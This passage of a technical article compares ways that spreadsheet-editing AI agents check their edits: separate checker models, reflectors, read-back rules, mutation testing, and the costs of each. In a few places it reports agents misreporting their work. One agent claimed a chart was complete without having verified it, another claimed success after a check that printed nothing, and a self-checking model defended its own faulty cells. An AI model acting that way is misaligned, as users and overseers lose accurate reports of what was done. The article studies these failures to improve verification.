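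The loop accounts for a small part of the agent's advantage over the plain model. Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt scored 80.25% on the public leaderboard. Better instructions and the software around the model raised the score to 89.75% before the loop made any repairs.

Another run might not give the same six repairs. Server failures disrupted an earlier run of the same setup, in which the agent solved 356 tasks, and results differed between the two runs on 11 tasks. Dastidar treats differences of less than about 3 points between runs as unresolved.

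### Why recalculation may not be the weak point

Recalculation shows what each formula returns, but the checker still has to decide whether that is what the user wanted. Suppose a user of the orders workbook asks for the total of all orders worth 30 or more, and the agent writes =SUMIF(E2:E7,">30"). LibreOffice correctly returns 90, the sum of Clark's and Evans's orders. The answer should be 180, because three other orders are worth exactly 30. To catch this, the checker has to notice that the criterion should be ">=30" or add up the orders itself.

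Dastidar argues that this comparison explains most of the gap to the leaderboard's top system, which scored 94.25% with its own spreadsheet engine. He thinks a comparison that follows fixed rules would have caught many of the 32 missed faults.

This is plausible, but Leni had not yet sorted the 32 faults by cause. Some may come from LibreOffice calculating a formula differently from the reference file. Others may come from both models misreading the request. Fixed rules wouldn't help with a misreading, because someone would still have to work out the correct answer, 180, from the request.

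The checker may also have had too little information. It received the recalculated cells that weren't empty, so it could easily miss a result that the agent had failed to write. Dastidar doesn't describe any comparison with the original workbook. An agent with a snapshot of the original could give the checker a list of every changed cell with its old and new contents, which would make missing results and unrequested changes easier to see.

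### The editing model as its own checker

Leni also tried the loop with Opus 4.6 checking its own edits, and the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. According to Dastidar, the model tended to justify the cells it had just written instead of flagging them.

This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run. If both runs had about 40 faulty outputs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. The test also changed two things at once, since Leni-Cell-S is a separate model and Leni trained it specially for this job. Testing a general model from another provider would have helped separate the two effects, but Leni didn't do this. Leni-Cell-S also isn't fully independent of Opus, because Leni trained it partly on Opus 4.6's answers.

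*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested separate checkers on a larger scale, with seven newer models. The tasks were in programming, not spreadsheets. They came from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a command line, and SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes bugs in real software.

In the most accurate self-checking design, the software around the agent blocked its attempt to finish and prompted it to keep working, early enough to leave time for repairs. In the other approach, Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap general model, reviewed the work. It started without the agent's history, ran its own tests and reported problems, but couldn't edit anything.

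Both approaches improved accuracy by similar amounts. Self-checking added an average of 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench Verified, while a reviewer that saw only the task and the agent's changes added 6.9 and 6.6. Costs differed much more. Designs that refused the agent's first attempt cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as no check, while the review designs cost at most 1.25 times as much. So a useful checker doesn't seem to need special training, and lower cost is at least as strong a reason to use a separate one as higher accuracy.

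The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, the same reviewer added 17.2 points for Kimi-K2.7-Code and nothing for GLM-5.2, which gained 11.5 points from self-checking. It would make sense to test a checker with the model that will do the editing.

In one example, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and the agent's own tests passed. A second model reviewed the work by trying an input that pushed a number below zero, and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original didn't. A second model could also help check a workbook by choosing which inputs to change before recalculating.

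A separate checker doesn't always add much. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to review spreadsheet programs that ran without errors but might have done the wrong thing. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 30.4% on SpreadsheetBench and from 25.3% to 26.2% on a second benchmark. They gained more, 2.4 and 3.9 points, by generating four programs for each task and choosing a workbook that at least two of them produced, but this requires doing the edit four times.

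### A reviewer that sees before-and-after statistics

*SheetCompass* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet agent whose reviewer gets some of the before-and-after comparison that Leni's checker seems to lack. One model explores the workbook, a second writes the code, and the reviewer, called the reflector, turns the request into a checklist. After the code runs, the reflector receives statistics on the workbook from before and after the edit, along with a summary of the differences. It then marks the result as pass, fail or suspicious and sends back its objections.

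In one task, the workbook had a discount of 0.15, and the agent calculated revenue as quantity × price − discount. The formula ran without errors, but the reflector flagged that a number between 0 and 1 was unlikely to be an amount of money, and the agent changed the formula to quantity × price × (1 − discount). For Adams's order of 3 units at 10, the two versions give 29.85 and 25.50. Statistics alone wouldn't show which formula is right, so the check also relied on knowledge of how discounts usually work.

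He and colleagues measured the reflector's contribution by removing it, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. Accuracy fell from 71.3% to 61.5% on SheetCopilotBench, from 52.3% to 45.1% on SheetRM, and from 22.0% to 16.2% on SpreadsheetBench under strict scoring. The share of programs that ran successfully fell by only about two points on the first two benchmarks, which suggests that the reflector mostly caught programs that ran but did the wrong thing.

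A gain of 9.8 points looks far better than Leni's 1.5, but Leni's agent had far fewer faults left to repair. A fairer comparison is the share of failed tasks that each check turned into successes, after subtracting any it broke:

| Check | Benchmark | Correct without it | Correct with it | Share of failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small separate model (Dastidar) | SpreadsheetBench Verified | 89.75% | 91.25% | 15% |
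| Agent told to keep working (Zhang and colleagues) | Terminal-Bench | 55.1% | 61.1% | 13% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 70.9% | 77.2% | 22% |
| Separate reviewer (Zhang and colleagues) | Terminal-Bench | 55.1% | 62.0% | 15% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 70.9% | 77.5% | 23% |
| Reflector (He and colleagues) | SheetCopilotBench | 61.5% | 71.3% | 25% |
| | SheetRM | 45.1% | 52.3% | 13% |
| | SpreadsheetBench, strict | 16.2% | 22.0% | 7% |
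| Trained reviewer (Wang and colleagues) | SpreadsheetBench | 30.0% | 30.4% | 1% |

The models and tasks differ too much to rank the checks. But no check repaired more than about a quarter of the failures, so an agent shouldn't treat a model's approval as proof that a workbook is correct.

He and colleagues found that a second round of corrections helped, but accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after a third or fourth, partly because the agent made unhelpful changes to its code.

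### How agents check large workbooks

Business workbooks are usually much larger than the files in these tests. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 tasks, mostly in finance, with an average of 11.8 sheets per workbook. It scores the edits in two ways. One score is the share of required cells that the agent got right, and the other is the share of workbooks in which every cell was right, including those the agent should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models, all from around early 2026:

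| Task | Average number of cells to change | Required cells correct | Whole workbook correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 66 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial modelling | 1,165 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 657 | 50.4% | 12.0% |

Newer models would probably score higher, but some gap between the two scores is likely to remain, because a single wrong cell fails the whole workbook. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of getting each of 1,165 cells right, independently of the others, it would get them all right only 31% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, though, because one bad formula affects many cells. The strict score may also reject a few acceptable solutions that differ from the reference.

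The benchmark paper also sorts the agents' steps into three phases: inspecting the workbook, implementing the change and verifying it by rereading the modified cells. When looking for errors, both models compared spent over 60% of their steps on inspection. Even so, Opus 4.6 failed most often because it hadn't inspected the workbook enough or had changed the wrong cells. Rereading the modified cells is a poor way to find out that they were the wrong ones, because the agent looks at the same cells again.

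Other checks would have easily caught some of the failures. In one task, the agent had to correct only font colours, but it also changed a value from −0.3 to 0.3. A comparison with the snapshot would have flagged that change. In a banking model, the agent filled in 73 cells and got three right. It also broke an existing formula, which then showed #VALUE! instead of 0.0236, so even a scan for error values would have found a problem.

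An agent can also misread its own check. Opus 4.6 tried three times to confirm that a chart it was building had all four data series. No attempt confirmed it, and one search found no charts at all, but the agent reported that the file contained all four series. The chart met three of its 23 criteria. The instructions that Gao and colleagues developed address this by telling the agent to claim success only for what it has verified.

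Many agents don't recalculate consistently unless someone requires it. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) examines agents that built financial models with live formulas and could choose whether to recalculate them. Agents that recalculated less than half the time failed the balance-sheet check on 32.2% of completed tasks, compared with 22.6% for the others. Better agents may recalculate more often, so the difference doesn't show how much recalculation helped.

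In one of those tasks, LibreOffice hung, and the agent began each later check with a command to stop any process with "soffice" in its command line. The check's own command line contained that word, so the command stopped three of the checks before they ran. Each returned empty output without an error. The agent saw the remaining #VALUE! errors only on its last turn, when it could no longer fix them. An agent should have each check print a definite result, such as the number of cells compared, and treat empty output as a failure.

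### Requiring the agent to read the file back

Lan and colleagues, who adapted Anthropic's spreadsheet skill for weaker models, first told the agent to recalculate after every edit. With GPT-4.1 mini, the agent then recalculated often, but its checks weren't always useful. In seven failed tasks, it recalculated or did some other superficial check and then stopped. In one task, it only listed the file's name and size. In another, it read back D4:G4 when the answer belonged in D3:G3. In a third, it ran a check that printed nothing and then claimed success.

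The version for GPT-5.4 mini therefore makes reading the file back a condition for delivery. After every edit, the agent has to reopen the saved workbook and compare the target cells with what the task requires. In a small area, it checks every cell it was supposed to fill. In a large one, it checks at least four:

- the first edited cell
- the last edited cell
- a cell at a boundary
- a cell that would show the most likely mistake in the logic

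The agent marks each check as a pass or a fail. If any check fails, the agent has to repair the workbook, recalculate it and read it back again.

Adams's order is a good boundary case for the total of orders worth 30 or more because it is worth exactly 30. An agent that checks whether the formula includes it should notice that ">30" leaves it out. Four checks are enough to find a formula that stops too early or uses the wrong rule throughout, but they can easily miss a single bad cell in the middle of 10,000 rows.

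With the adapted skill, GPT-5.4 mini solved 51.5% of the SpreadsheetBench tasks, compared with 39.5% with Anthropic's original and 48.0% with no skill. Lan and colleagues also changed many other instructions, so it isn't clear how much the read-back rule contributed. The rule also has the agent judge its own results, and it could be too lenient, as Opus 4.6 may have been in Leni's test.

For GPT-4.1 mini, Lan and colleagues' system also proposed reading back one row or cell that the edit should not have changed. This check can reveal a formula that the agent filled too far down, but comparing every cell outside the edit scope would find many more unintended changes.

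## What each check catches and what it costs

Running every check after every edit would take time and raise more false alarms. To choose among the checks, an agent has to know which faults each one can find. The table below covers nine faults, planted one at a time in the orders workbook.

For a fair comparison, the agent knows the correct counts for the edit, and the key checksum is the polynomial fingerprint. The record hash covers an order's inputs and its recalculated line total. In the perturbation check, the agent sets the unit prices to 1, each order's quantity to a different power of ten, and the tax rate to 0.25, then reads every result.

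| Fault | Error scan | Formula count | Formula patterns | Dependency comparison | Perturbation | Row count | Key checksum | Record hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's line total replaced by 50 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sum shortened to E2:E6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Order 1007 inserted with openpyxl, references not updated | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
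| New tax column typed as constants | No | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evans's order deleted in Excel by mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IDs 1002 and 1005 changed to 1003 and 1004 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer column sorted alone | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rows sorted with formula text copied verbatim | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
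| Tax rate set to 0.15 when the user asked for 0.25 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Perturbation and record hashes together catch eight of the nine faults, more than any other pair. Only the record hash catches the customer column being sorted without the other columns, and only perturbation catches the typed constants without depending on what the agent expected.

### The surprising entries

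The error scan catches none of the nine faults, because they all leave normal-looking values. It would catch a deleted price column, but the table has no such fault.

The inserted row is marked "unclear" for formula patterns because a correct insertion also changes them. When Excel inserts the row and the agent widens the sum, two existing formulas, the sum and Summary B2, get new patterns. In the damaged file, only the sum gets a new pattern, so an agent that preferred the version with fewer changed patterns would choose the damaged one.

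For the typed tax column, three entries depend on whether the agent expected formulas there or, because of its instructions, constants.

Seven checks catch the deleted order, but three of them work only because every order has a formula, and perturbation also needs formulas. In a list without formulas, such as the laboratory results in the Covid-19 case, only the row count, key checksum and record hash would detect the loss.

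The record hash misses Clark's overwritten line total because 50 is still the correct result.

### Why no check catches the wrong tax rate

With a tax rate of 0.15, Summary B3 shows 230 instead of 250. The user asked for a change to B1, so that cell is within the edit scope, and every formula uses the new rate correctly. Perturbation can't catch the error either, because it replaces 0.15 with a test value before reading any results.

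The correct rate is in the request but not in the workbook. Similarly, Aburas (2019) says in *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* that it is almost impossible to check whether a spreadsheet is correct without understanding its purpose.

The agent has to turn the request into expected values. Gao and colleagues developed instructions for a second agent that grades the edits. Before looking at the output, this grader must use the request and the original workbook to work out what a correct result contains. It computes the answer itself where it can, then compares the original and edited workbooks cell by cell.

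If the agent writes down the values it expects, "B1 = 0.25, B3 = 250", before the edit, a simple comparison catches the mistake. Writing them down afterwards is less reliable, because someone who has already seen 230 may find a reason to accept it.

Some requests are ambiguous. If the tax rate is 20% and the subtotal is 200, "Raise the tax rate by 5%" could mean a new rate of 25% or 21%, which give totals of 250 and 242. If the agent writes down the wrong interpretation, its check will still pass, so it should ask the user which one they meant or state which one it chose.

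### Measuring catch rates with planted faults

The table shows what can happen in one small file. It doesn't give catch rates, because nobody knows how often agents make each of these mistakes, and a small variation can change an entry. For example, if a user asks the agent to delete Evans's order and it deletes Davis's instead, the row count and formula count are both right, but the key checksum catches the mistake.

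The mix of faults may also change as agents do more of the work. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, a 2026 analysis, argues that AI may make fewer small slips but can repeat a systematic error. If an agent fills a whole new column with the same wrong formula, comparing the cells with each other won't reveal the error because they all match.

Mutation testing offers a way to measure catch rates. Software developers use it to test their tests: they plant a small fault in a program and see whether the tests notice. Abraham and Erwig (2009), in *Mutation Operators for Spreadsheets*, adapted the method by defining operators, which are rules for planting typical spreadsheet mistakes. Three of them would work like this in the orders workbook:

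| Operator | Original | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink a range at one end | =SUM(E2:E7) | =SUM(E2:E6) |
| Replace a formula with its current value | =C4*D4 | 50 |
| Replace a reference with a nearby one | =C4*D4 | =C4*D5 |

Each faulty copy is a mutant, and a test "kills" it if the mutant's output differs from the original's. The mutation score is

killed mutants / non-equivalent mutants × 100%

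An equivalent mutant gives the same output as the original for every input, so no test of results can detect it. Extending the sum to =SUM(E1:E7) creates one as long as E1 holds a text heading, because SUM ignores text. Abraham and Erwig leave such mutants out of the score because they would lower the scores of good tests. It makes sense to count them separately for an agent's checks, since a pattern comparison would flag the longer range and the user might still want to know about it.

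Abraham and Erwig also tried planting two faults at once. Tests that were good at catching single faults did about as well or better on files with two, so one fault per file is probably enough for a first measurement. This doesn't hold for faults that cancel out, like the two changed IDs that leave a plain sum of IDs the same.

Roy, van Deursen and Hermans (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Automatically Inferred Invariants in Detecting Regression Faults*, used these operators, plus one for wrong input data, to evaluate a different check. They used a program called Daikon to find regularities in eight worksheets, such as a price that was always at least 1.51, and turned these into tests. They then planted 166 faults in the cells that the tests covered.

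The tests caught 54 of the faults, or 33%, but the rate for individual sheets ranged from 0% to 88%. They worked best on columns that always held the same value and worst on columns with only a few permitted values, because a fault often swapped one permitted value for another. They also caught few shortened ranges or formulas replaced by their values. An average catch rate can therefore be a poor guide to how well a check will work on a particular workbook.

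Roy and colleagues reported no false alarms, but they could not have found any because every change they made was a fault. A useful measurement of false alarms has to include correct edits, which agents also make.

Abraham and Erwig designed the operators for a single version of a spreadsheet and note that the operators also don't cover errors from inserting or deleting rows. Measuring an agent's checks would require new operators for these errors and for faulty sorts.

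*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, a 2026 study of software tests, suggests how to plant faults around an edit. It changes the functions that a code update modified and, where relevant, other functions in the same class. It discards faults that the project's existing tests already catch, then keeps only those that at least one newly written test can detect. For workbooks, the procedure could be:

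1. Collect real workbooks before and after a correct edit, along with the user's request.
2. Run the checks on these pairs. Any flag is a false alarm.
3. Plant one fault in or near the edited cells of each finished workbook.
4. Remove faults that make no difference to the workbook's present or future results or to its records.
5. Run the checks again and calculate the catch rate for each type of fault.

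It would also help to submit the original workbook as if it were the finished one. When Wu and Wu did this with 50 of their hardest tasks, the unchanged files got full marks for preserving content and zero for making the requested changes. An agent whose checks only look for damage would therefore accept an unedited file.

Estimating a check's catch rate and false-alarm rate takes a fairly large sample. If a check catches 80 of 100 planted faults, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. If it raises no false alarms on 100 correct edits, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

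### Time spent reading and recalculating

Several checks can share the same work:

| Checks | What they need from each version | Recalculations of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Formula count, formula patterns, dependency comparison | Formulas | None |
| Row count, key checksum | Typed-in values | None |
| Error scan, record hash with line totals | Results | One |
| Perturbation | Results after every test | One per test |

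The first five checks need only one pass over the formulas and constants, so an agent that already counts formulas can add row counts and key checksums with little extra work. A second pass reads the recalculated results. Fully comparing the original and edited versions therefore takes four passes, two for each, although the agent can save the data from the original and reuse it.

A pass over a large workbook can be slow. openpyxl's *Performance* reports that reading one large file in read-only mode took 55 to 66 seconds in tests with versions from around 2019. Opening the file took about a second, and going through the cells took the rest. At that speed, four passes would take about four minutes. A later edition of *Performance* reports 47 seconds for the same file when several processes read it in parallel.

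Memory can be a bigger problem than time. In its normal mode, openpyxl uses about 50 times the file's size in memory, or 2.5 GB for a 50 MB workbook. Read-only mode keeps memory use nearly constant regardless of file size, according to openpyxl's *Optimised Modes*, so it suits checks that read each cell once.

Recalculation time depends more on the type of formula than on the number of cells. *Performance Benchmark*, from MESCIUS, which sells spreadsheet software, reports that a workbook with 100,000 rows and 10 columns took 0.39 seconds to open, and its one column of formulas took 0.03 seconds to calculate. In Microsoft's *Excel performance*, a workbook with 10,000 live-data functions and 10,000 lookups that depended on them took 10.2 seconds to recalculate fully before Microsoft improved how Excel handles live data.

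Few published timings exist for LibreOffice, which Anthropic's script uses. Jahn's *Calc, efficiency gap, external workbook, parametric URL* gives 2.5 seconds in Excel and 65 seconds in LibreOffice for the same report. That workbook used INDIRECT to run many conditional sums over other files, so the gap should be much smaller for most workbooks. But 65 seconds is more than twice the script's default time limit, so an agent should time how long the original workbook takes to recalculate before it plans its checks.

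Perturbation multiplies the recalculation time. Changing Summary B3's 13 inputs one at a time in both versions takes 26 recalculations, or 13 minutes at 30 seconds each. The powers-of-ten test changes all the inputs together, so it needs one recalculation per version, or one minute in total.

The tests can be faster in live Excel, which Microsoft says tracks dependencies to minimize calculation. Live Excel also avoids opening and saving the file for each test, which Anthropic's script has to do.

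A dependency comparison needs no recalculation, but finding a cell's dependents can be slow. In the worst cases, it took up to 49 seconds in Tang and colleagues' tests without compression.

### What rereading the sheet costs in tokens

A language model could instead read both versions of the sheet and look for differences. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If an order takes about 15 tokens, a list of 10,000 orders takes 150,000. *TreasuryQA Bench*, a 2026 benchmark that tests agents on scanned financial records, lists a price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, reading the list once would cost $0.60, and reading both versions $1.20.

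The model also receives the earlier conversation again at each later step. The provider charges less for text it has already stored, $0.20 per million tokens for Opus 5.5, but keeping both versions in the conversation for 20 more steps would add another $1.20. For comparison, the model's average cost for a whole attempt in the benchmark was $1.56.

A script can compare the same two files and return a report of about 150 tokens, which costs less than a tenth of a cent to read. Writing a 500-token script costs one cent at the listed output price of $20 per million tokens, and the agent can reuse it. The report should give the total number of differences but list only the first 20 or so, because a badly damaged workbook could otherwise produce a report as long as the sheet.

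If the model needs the workbook's structure, it can read a summary. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (Cheng, 2026) describes one that groups cells by data type and R1C1 formula. For a sales table in A1:E910, the summary lists each column's heading, type, formula if there is one, and a few values from the top and bottom. The model then retrieves the cells it needs.

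Cheng tested the summary with GPT-4.1 on 50 spreadsheet questions. On the 27 questions where the model still needed cell contents, it requested 77% fewer cells and used 86% fewer total tokens than it did without the summary. Without the summary, the model failed at least one of three attempts on 22 of the 50 questions. With the summary, it succeeded every time on 16 of those 22. Cheng works for the company that sells the tool and chose the questions partly from its own database, so the reductions may be smaller elsewhere.

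Two other ways of selecting content use many more tokens than a short report from a script. *From Rows to Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on spreadsheet questions, reports an average of 7,691 tokens per question when a system retrieves only the relevant parts of a workbook, compared with 12,745 for an earlier method that compresses the sheet.

A summary can't replace a comparison, though. Cheng's summary shows only the edges of each range, so it stays the same if an edit changes a unit price in row 500. A script that compares every cell with the original finds the change.

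### False alarms and the edit scope

A false alarm takes the agent time to investigate and may lead it to "repair" a correct workbook, a risk that Dastidar's formula includes. Running more checks makes false alarms more likely. If eight checks each independently flag 2% of correct edits, about 15% of correct edits get at least one flag.

False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are faulty, and a set of checks catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the correct edits. The checks then flag 40 faulty edits and about 48 correct ones, so most flags are wrong. If they flag only 1% of the correct edits, about 80% of the flags are right. Reducing false alarms can therefore help the agent more than catching a few more faults.

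An edit scope that is too narrow causes false alarms, and one that is too wide lets unintended changes go undetected. For example, if an agent means to change only Adams's quantity but declares the whole Orders sheet as its scope, it will also accept an accidental change to Evans's price.

The work depends on the edit. If the edit changes a quantity, the agent names one cell, and a program can trace the results that depend on it. If the edit adds a row, the agent also has to map old addresses to new ones and decide which ranges should grow. If the edit sorts rows, the agent has to match records by their keys. As with the expected values, the agent should write down the scope before editing.

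### Which checks to run after each type of edit

It makes sense to first run the checks that need no recalculation, because recalculating the file is pointless if an edit has removed all the formulas. Perturbation should come last, because its results are hard to interpret while the spreadsheet still has known faults.

| Edit | Before recalculating | After recalculating |
|---|---|---|
| Change a value | Compare every cell outside the edit scope | Error scan, then expected results |
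| Insert a row | Hash the old records' inputs, count formulas, compare dependencies | Error scan, then expected totals |
| Sort | Compare formula patterns, list outside formulas that read only some of the rows | Error scan, then record hashes and the order test |
| Rewrite a formula | Compare every cell outside the edit scope, compare dependencies | Error scan, then perturbation in both versions |

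A value edit needs the fewest checks because no cell moves. If the other 38 filled cells in the orders workbook have the same contents as before, the formulas, links and keys are unchanged. The edit also serves as a perturbation, because the results that depend on the changed cell should change too.

After inserting an order, the agent hashes the inputs of every record. Six hashes should match the original, and the seventh should belong to the new order, so the agent doesn't need a separate row count or key checksum. The dependency comparison is the most important check here because it finds both broken references in the table. Perturbation is worth adding if the workbook uses INDIRECT or OFFSET.

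A sort shouldn't change any record, so if the record hashes match before and after it, the row count and keys are also right. The agent still needs to check the order of the list and the formulas outside it.

After rewriting a formula, the agent can save a recalculation by comparing dependencies first. If it changes Summary B3 from =B2*(1+B1) to =B2*1.2, the formula no longer references the tax rate in B1, and the agent can fix this before running any tests. Perturbation then finds mistakes that leave the references intact, such as a wrong sign.

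Before filling a whole column with a new formula, the agent should check one row against a manual calculation, as the adapted skill from Lan and colleagues requires. If that row is wrong, the agent can fix the formula before running a full round of checks on the column.
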